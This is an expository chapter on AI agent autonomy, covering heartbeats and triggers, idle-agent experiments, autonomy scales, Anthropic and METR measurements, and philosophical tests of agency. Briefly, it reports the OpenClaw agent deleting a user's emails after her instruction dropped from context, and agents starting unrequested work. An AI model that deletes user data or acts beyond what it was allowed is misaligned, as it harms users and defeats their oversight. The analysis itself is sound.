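Schedules are the oldest way to start a run without a person. Operating systems have had timers for decades, and a harness can use one to start a run at seven every morning with a stored prompt, such as "summarise last night's error reports". With an event trigger, a program watches for something like a new email or a changed database record, then starts a run with the details in its context. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 products and found six whose agents can start like this and finish with no human involvement, among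 them Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Gemini Enterprise and n8n.

A periodic self-check, or heartbeat, also uses a timer, but its prompt is a general instruction to look through notes, messages and unfinished work and act on anything that needs attention. If the model responds that nothing does, the harness waits for the next interval. A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 48 checks a day, and nearly all of them may lead to no action. A schedule specifies the task as well as the time, whereas someone who sets up a heartbeat decides only when to prompt the model, and the model's output determines whether any work follows.

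OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Yue's emails, has both a heartbeat and scheduled jobs, and users can give it a text file listing things to check. On a heartbeat, a vague instruction like "be proactive" can be enough to make the agent start work that nobody requested. Yue had tried to remove that instruction from her agent's files.

By late 2026 large companies were offering such agents to the public. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked, using the accounts the user has connected. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for its competing agent, Muse, in a month and a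 half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). With such agents, the user's role shifts from making requests to connecting accounts and choosing settings in advance.

### Agents with no task

A heartbeat leaves the choice of work partly to the model. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models from four companies with no assigned work. Each model ran three times in a ReAct loop that never ended by itself, and its final answer in one cycle became its input for the next. Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". The only tools were a store for notes and a way to message the operator, who sent brief replies and usually wrote only when messaged.

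None of the runs stayed idle. Szeider sorted them into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project (systematic production), some experimented on their own behaviour (methodological self-inquiry), and some wrote philosophy about their own nature (recursive conceptualization).

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
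| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 worked on algorithms modelled on ant colonies, in which simulated ants mark good routes with scent. It proposed a "negative" scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics for a small case and wrote a program to test the idea. It had no tool for running code, so in the last cycle it traced the program in text and listed four bugs. In another run, Gemini tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. Sonnet sent people an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7.

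The prompt probably explains a good deal of this. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is close to giving it a task. The model had no web access and no files, so its own situation was one of the few subjects available. In at least one run, the operator's replies encouraged this further by telling Gemini that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design and does not take them as signs of self-awareness.

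The differences between models are harder to attribute to the setup, since all six had the same prompt and tools. Szeider set all six to low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, which should make a model's runs similar, but Grok 4 produced a different pattern each time even at 0. With three runs per model, the table shows tendencies of particular 2025 models and little about AI agents in general.

Szeider suggests that such tendencies could surface in deployed agents when a request is ambiguous or a task runs out. That is plausible for a heartbeat with an empty checklist, but these runs alone are not enough to establish it, because a deployed agent's context is full of a user's emails, files and plans, which can give it many other things to do.

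### Five levels of permission

In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale that ranks autonomy by the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies it to the expiry bug in `auth.ts`.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | In the bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs and decides | The user asks what a line does, then edits it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, delegate and carry out the work | The user rewrites a test while the agent edits the file |
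| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice or preferences | The agent asks how long logins should last, then makes the edit |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only at risky or preselected steps | The agent fixes the bug and asks before publishing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything while the user watches | The agent publishes the code, and the user reads the log |

The levels describe how people set up a system, so the same weights can work at any of them. The scale doesn't cover how a run begins, so an agent that acts alone is at level 5 whether a person started it by typing a request or an incoming email triggered it with no person present.

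Staufer and colleagues used the scale in their Index, which covers products available by the end of 2025. A product had to meet four criteria of agency. For autonomy, it had to reach at least level 2. For goal complexity, it had to make three or more tool calls by itself from a general request, which is a low requirement, since the short bug fix took eight. For environmental interaction, it needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools. For generality, it had to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Further criteria restricted the Index to prominent, general-purpose products that people can use without programming. Of 95 candidates, 30 met all the criteria.

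| Type | Products | Examples | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed |

Some ranges start below the entry requirement because one product can offer both plain chat and long research tasks. ChatGPT Agent covers levels 2 to 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, at levels 4 to 5, starts working once the user sends a request and gives them little opportunity to steer it before it finishes.

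The split between design and deployment is especially clear in business agents. With HubSpot's Breeze, an employee fills in a template and chooses which actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent with an automatic trigger can run in the background without approval. A person may therefore set up an agent carefully once and have no part in the thousands of runs that follow.

An observer also needs a record of what the agent does and a way to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action records in 10 of the 30 products and documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20. Four products that run autonomously, including Breeze and n8n, had no documented stop option. The findings come from public documents and some demonstrations, not experiments, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so undocumented stop options may exist. The Index is good evidence of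 what companies tell their customers but weaker evidence of how the products behave.

### What happened in millions of sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how agents behave in use. It draws on whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's own product, and on 998,481 random tool calls from the service that other companies use to build their own agents. The researchers could examine those tool calls only one at a time. Claude classified the material because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

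A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the model starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Users may have become more trusting or more ambitious, and the product also improved.

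The researchers acknowledge that turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and subagents working in parallel shorten it further.

Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among new users to around 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every action and instead watching for trouble. That fits both trends, but the experienced group is unusual, because people who disliked working this way had probably left long before reaching 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached that number by the time of publication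 had averaged about five sessions a day.

Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35 per cent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches.

Of the tool calls from other companies' agents, 80 per cent appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on minimal ones (87 per cent). Claude also scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Heartbeat checks, in which an agent looks at the state of a computer system without being asked, got 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

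Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the sampled calls. If such calls were spread evenly, a run of 104 steps, the average in Hu and colleagues' programming experiment, would contain at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.992^{104} \approx 0.57$$

These actions are surely not spread evenly across runs. A coding run may contain none, while a customer-service agent may send an email in every run. The calculation still shows why a small share of actions can affect a large share of runs.

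All these figures come from one company's customers, and nearly half of the sampled tool calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73 per cent. But some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and a person may have reviewed work later, where the researchers could not see it.

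Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. As part of its case, it compares the longest turns, which last 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of nearly five hours. But, as Anthropic points out, the five hours are how long a person would take. An agent six times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been close to the model's limit. The smooth growth in turn length between model releases is better evidence of unused capability.

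### Newer figures from 2026

The automatic-approval figures are already out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a new default setting on several subscription plans. A classifier, a separate model that sorts inputs into categories, checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In February users had to opt in to automatic approval, but many now have it by default, so a high rate of automatic approval no longer indicates much about their trust. The setting is also hard to place on the five-level scale, because the user is an observer while software approves the actions.

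In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judged results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays" from this work is the total running time of all agents and subagents, or 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The figure therefore doesn't show how long any one agent ran, since twenty-five agents running for an hour each would produce about the same total as one agent running around the clock.

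A count of tasks finished without help is more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Human effort | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's earlier success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in. The rates roughly doubled or more in seven months, but in October agents still did not complete most tasks in either group without a person.

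### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of capability. METR gives each model a suite of tasks with known or estimated human completion times, lets it attempt each task several times and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve that METR then fits to the results:

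$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers estimated for each model. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the task length at which the model succeeds with some other probability $p$, one rearranges the equation to

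$$\frac{1}{p} - 1 = \left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{\beta}$$

and solves for $t$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$, its 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of that, or one hour, because $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$. Its 99 per cent horizon is 4/99 of an hour, or about two and a half minutes. A flatter curve makes the drop larger. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 80 per cent horizon is a sixteenth of the 50 per cent horizon, or 15 minutes. Ord's half-life model would put the 80 per cent horizon at 77 minutes, about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

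METR says its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than people who already know it.

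### Why the strongest models outgrew the tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

METR has too few tasks that strong models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the position of the success curve depends heavily on a few results and on the shape METR assumes for the curve.

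METR's own checks on Opus 4.6 show how heavily its estimated time horizon depends on the choice of tasks and the shape of the fitted curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven, mostly because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. In another check, METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though it improved the model's record. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and removing them made it steeper, so it fell to 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

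In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) updated METR's measurements with a suite that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it increases tenfold each year.

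The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

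Making tasks longer does not settle what kinds of task to include. Software can check the results of most of METR's tasks, and of most of the work that companies use to train models by reinforcement learning. The November update also included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

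### From tests to everyday work

METR's formula also gives a rough way to compare its tests with OpenAI's figures on everyday research. If tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, the March figures give $\beta \approx 1$ and a 50 per cent horizon of about 51 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of that, or 13 minutes. The October figures give a 50 per cent horizon of 2.2 hours but a flatter curve, with $\beta \approx 0.66$, so the 80 per cent horizon is only 16 minutes. On these numbers, agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. However, each curve rests on only two data points, and the 80 per cent values lie far below the range of the data.

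Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result. He compares company data with an extrapolated 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours and finds that the horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

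Part of that gap comes from comparing different things. The 26.7 hours are projected from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. Users also sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than failure, which can't happen on a METR task because no user is present. In Anthropic's study, 7 per cent of interruptions happened because users already had enough help to continue alone, and 5 per cent because they had changed their requirements.

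Supervision habits don't fully explain how much deployed agents do on their own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of having software check it.

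How much an agent can do on its own depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to customers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A team with those success rates could sensibly let an agent monitor a training run overnight but still have someone read every line of serving code it writes.

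## Tests for telling an agent from a program that only produces output

Under the working definition used so far, an agent has to observe the effects of its actions and then choose again. Running unattended is not enough, since payroll software can do that for years and hardly anyone would call it an agent. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed other tests, some easier to pass and some much harder.

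Five cases make it possible to compare them:

- A stored file: a model's weights on a disk, with nothing running.
- A single query: a user asks a model why a login test fails and reads the answer.
- A scripted workflow: every night, a program sends each new customer email to a model, which labels it "complaint", "order" or "other". The program then moves the email to the folder of that name.
- A coding agent: the one that fixed the expiry check in `auth.ts`.
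- A personal agent: one like OpenClaw, whose heartbeat lets it start work that nobody has requested.

### Actions that change later input

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent then in use. One, from a leading textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time. The agent pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

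A payroll program fails Franklin and Graesser's test because its payments don't normally change the data it reads next month, and because it stops after each run until something calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text while a person types might pass. The condition that an agent pursue "its own agenda" is weaker than it sounds, since Franklin and Graesser also accept goals that a designer has built in. A thermostat and a bacterium therefore both pass. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and suggest adding requirements to pick out more useful classes of agent.

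The definition's weakness is that someone must first specify the environment. Franklin and Graesser note that a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. The problem is worse with language models, because every token a model produces goes back into its context and affects the next one. If the context counts as the environment, a model writing a poem acts on its environment with every token. If the environment must be outside the model's own text, such as a disk or an inbox, the single query fails the test and the coding agent passes. The scripted workflow does move emails, but the model gets no input showing where they went.

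### Goals as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging whether something is an agent by what helps an observer predict its behaviour. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The intentional stance suits a program that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the program's mechanical description is a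 long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

As with the Go program, nobody can predict the coding agent's next command by reading billions of weights, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to make the tests pass will expect another edit after a failed test. The difficulty is that the usefulness of this assumption depends on the observer. A being that could do all the arithmetic in its head would not need to mention goals to predict either the coding agent or a human programmer.

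Orseau and colleagues turned the stance into a calculation. An observer compares two explanations of a sequence of actions $y$. One treats the system as a device, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, and the other treats it as an agent, which moves towards a goal with occasional errors. With equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)}$$

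where $M_g(y)$ is the probability of those actions averaged over all the goals considered, and $M_d(y)$ is their probability averaged over all the devices. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals are the balloons. A device is a table that determines the next move from the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so about 280 trillion different tables.

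The scores below are negative logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so the lower score marks the better explanation.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, almost certainly |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 99.9 per cent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 92 per cent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another, if goals cannot change | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, almost certainly |
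| The same path, if goals can change | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, almost certainly |

Neither explanation fits the random path well, but the formula still divides all the probability between them. The last two rows show a bigger problem. The triangle makes exactly the same moves in both, yet the result changes from near certainty in one explanation to near certainty in the other because the observer has allowed for a change of mind. A personal agent that drops one job when a more urgent email arrives could also get either result, depending on whether the observer allows for this.

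### Acting for a reason

Many philosophers distinguish actions from other events by their causes. Barandiaran and Almendros contrast a person who reaches for a bicycle with one whom the wind pushes towards it. Both bodies may end up in the same place, but only the first person acts. Donald Davidson, whose essays from the 1960s and 1970s shaped the modern debate, held that an action is something a person does for a reason. The reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and it must cause the action.

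Davidson also pointed out that one event can have many descriptions. A man who flips a switch also lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar outside. He flipped the switch intentionally but didn't intentionally alert anyone. If OpenClaw acted at all when it emptied Summer Yue's inbox, deleting the emails was probably intentional in this sense, but disobeying her was not, because her instruction was no longer in the context.

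Davidson saw that his own condition was not sufficient. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but loosening his grip was not an action. The reason has to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

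Whether language models have beliefs and desires at all is also hard to decide. A model often writes a reason before it makes a tool call, but the written reason may not have affected the call. An experimenter can check this by editing the reason and seeing whether the call changes. Even if it does, someone could still deny that the reason expressed a belief.

### A causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the idea that agents act for reasons, but tested for it by experiment instead of by inspecting beliefs. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets its prices to make a profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton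 and colleagues point out that a test like Orseau's, which considers only what a system actually did, can mistake such a rock for an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

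$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Choosing right is now worth only 0.30, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if the ice gets so bad that $p$ falls to 0.25. If both numbers change, right is again the better choice. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do just as well as the real one in the original set-up, and would go on rolling right in all the others.

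Kenton and colleagues generalize this by giving every variable a second variable, its mechanism, which describes how the first depends on its causes. In the example, the variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the other two mechanisms are $p$ and $q$. An experimenter changes $p$ and $q$ one at a time, holding the other fixed, and records whether the decision rule changes.

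Two more checks identify the system's goals. The experimenter can test whether the system values something for its own sake by cutting that thing off from everything it leads to and seeing whether the decision rule still responds to changes in it. The mouse stops responding to the ice once the mouse's position has no effect on getting cheese, so position is only a means. The experimenter can also test whether the system responds because of its choice's effects by cutting the choice off from them. If the decision rule still responds, the response has some other cause.

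The system must be able to learn of each change, for example over repeated trials. If someone secretly moves the cheese and the mouse still turns right toward the old spot the first morning, it has not failed the test.

### Swapping two tools

Kenton and colleagues published the test two months before ReAct and applied it to diagrams of simpler systems, but it transfers easily to a model with tools. Suppose a user asks a personal agent to archive ten newsletters so that the user can still read them later. The agent has two tools with deliberately uninformative names. `tool_a` archives an email and `tool_b` permanently deletes it. The experimenter then swaps what the tools do.

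The table compares a script that always calls `tool_a` with an idealised agent that makes full use of whatever its context contains.

| Situation | Newsletters saved by the script | Newsletters saved by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 10 | 10 |
| Swap, with new tool descriptions in the context | 0 | 10 |
| Swap, with old descriptions, but each call returns "archived" or "deleted" | 0 | 9 |
| Swap, with old descriptions, and each call returns only "done" | 0 | 0 |

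In the third situation the agent loses one newsletter, reads "deleted" and uses the other tool for the remaining nine. In the fourth it does no better than the script, but this doesn't count against it, because nothing in its context could have revealed the swap.

The further checks matter more for language models than for mice. If the user no longer minds whether the newsletters survive, the swap should stop affecting the agent's choice, which would confirm that it was using the archive only to satisfy the request. In the next check, both tools archive emails and are clearly described as doing so. If the user changes the request from "archive" to "delete", neither tool will delete the emails, so an agent has no reason to prefer one over the other. A model that still moves from `tool_a` to `tool_b` is following the wording of the request and not the consequences of its calls. Because models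 learn so much from text, one could realistically pass the simple swap this way and fail the full test.

A single query can also pass part of the test. If a user pastes in the two descriptions and asks which tool to use, the model will give a different answer after an announced swap. The mouse also makes only one choice, so a single choice is enough for Kenton and colleagues if it has effects. Here, that means the user has to follow the advice. But a single query ends before any result comes back, so the model can't lose one newsletter and then save the other nine.

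### Adapting in training and adapting in a run

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the experimenter lets the change affect only the finished system or also the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that someone has rebuilt to cool the room. The thermostat works as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the new heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

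By that reasoning, a model with fixed weights should fail. The agent with the newsletters passes because information about the swap reaches it through the context. In the notation of the loop, with invented probabilities,

$$\pi_\theta(\text{tool\_b} \mid h) = 0.02 \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{tool\_b} \mid h + \text{"deleted"}) = 0.97$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same throughout the run. The policy adapts partway through if "policy" means the rule the system currently applies to newsletters, but not if it means the complete function from histories to actions. The first meaning is closer to the case of the mouse, which applies what it learned in earlier trials to the next one. Each newsletter is a trial, and the context retains what the system learned from it for use on later newsletters.

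When a run ends, the agent loses what it learned unless it has saved a note. If each whole run counts as one trial, an agent without a memory folder would delete the first newsletter again every morning and fail the test. Over the longer timescale of training, a company that trained a model with the tools swapped would get different weights, but anything with a designer can be changed in this way. The programmers of the scripted workflow would rewrite it if they heard about a swap, and the author of a book on locksmithing would revise it if locks changed. A test that tells agents from other products therefore has to exclude changes made by their designers.

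Kenton and colleagues often count adaptation that happened during training, and they have a good reason. In their example, a recommendation system learns from past clicks. If users had reacted differently to extreme content, training would have produced different recommendations. The finished system may therefore steer people's opinions in a directed way, even if it would never detect a change in how they react. For predicting harm, it makes little difference whether the system adapted last year or is adapting now. Butlin's criterion also considers this longer timescale, because it looks at how a system learned.

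The repair rates that Duan and colleagues measured show that real agents adapt within a run, but not reliably. A careful tester would have to report how often a system adapts and to what kind of signal, not only whether it adapts.

The formal method also makes the strong assumptions that agents respond in the best possible way to every change and that the experimenter can make every relevant change. When two agents have exactly the same goal, the algorithm merges them into one. Kenton and colleagues show this with a human and a robot assistant, and it would presumably happen with a programmer and a coding agent that share the goal of making the tests pass. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on their account but also requires an agent to be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. It notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people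 apply to humans.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Kenton and colleagues admit that their result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. They describe a learning system with an actor that chooses and a critic that scores the choices. Their method finds two agents when the diagram includes all the variables, and one when it includes fewer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system is an agent can be judged only relative to a reference frame, just as speed can be measured only relative to something else.

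Their argument takes four common conditions for agency and claims that each requires a prior choice:

- An agent has a boundary. But a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.
- An agent is the source of its actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not, but which causes count depends on the variables in the model.
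- An agent has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always demands 20 degrees could have the goal of 20 degrees. A goal that values every outcome at zero is consistent with any behaviour at all.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that links each input to an output is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

The last of these is the choice that decided whether the newsletter agent had a changing policy. Orseau and colleagues' triangle also supports the argument, since its classification depended on whether the observer allowed goals to change. Abel and colleagues say that the argument is purely philosophical so far. They offer no formal proof, mathematical definition of a frame, or rule for choosing one.

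The comparison with speed helps show how much depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, but whether the train hits the buffers doesn't depend on the frame. In the newsletter case, we can draw the boundary around the weights and the inference program, around these plus the harness, or around the whole set-up including the user. This choice changes what we call the agent, but not what happens after an announced swap. The newsletters are in the archive under all three descriptions, whereas with the script they are gone.

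Some frames are better than others. The four examples establish that an observer has to choose a frame, but Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice arbitrary. Treating the coding agent as trying to pass the tests predicts what it will do after a failure, whereas treating a rock as trying to convince all observers that it is a rock, one of their own examples, predicts nothing that physics doesn't. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames, and Kenton and colleagues add practical limits, such as including only variables that someone can measure and change. The choice of frame makes little difference to whether the stored file counts as an agent. The file produces no output to interpret, and if someone draws the boundary around both the file and the company that runs it, the company does the acting.

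### The case from embodied theories of mind

Barandiaran and Almendros would say that the tests so far count too many systems as agents. They concede that language models are agents under some respectable theories. If having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella is doing what a mind does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that this is too broad, because a machine's output is not automatically an action. They reverse Floridi's phrase and call language models a collective intelligence without agency.

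In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed a definition of agency with three conditions. Individuality means that the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. Normativity means that it has its own norms, which come from what it needs to continue. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interactions with the environment and regulates them according to those norms.

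A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it would otherwise fall apart, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whether or not anyone is watching. And it changes its own movement to get more sugar and less poison. This third condition is separate because someone else's actions can serve an individual's needs, as when a nurse cares for a hospital patient. Goals don't have to be biological. People also sustain connected habits and commitments, and a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is maintaining an identity as a philosopher.

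Language models fail the individuality condition, according to Barandiaran and Almendros, because people and hardware keep them running and nothing the models do contributes to this. Even identifying the individual is hard, since the weights are applied mechanically to any input and the processors would run any other computation just as well. Models fail on norms because engineers set their training objectives from outside and a wrong answer has no stakes for the model. A model can often find its own mistake when someone asks, but does not notice it unprompted. Barandiaran and Almendros judge models less harshly on asymmetry. A model reacts to prompts, but when its output returns as input, it partly shapes what it will react to next, and tools and memory increase this influence.

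Coding agents have since weakened one of these points. In the `auth.ts` example, the model found out that its first edit was wrong from a test it had itself requested, without a person pointing out the error. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the standard of success still came from the user and the test's author. That is true, but the dispute is then about whose norms the system follows rather than whether it notices errors.

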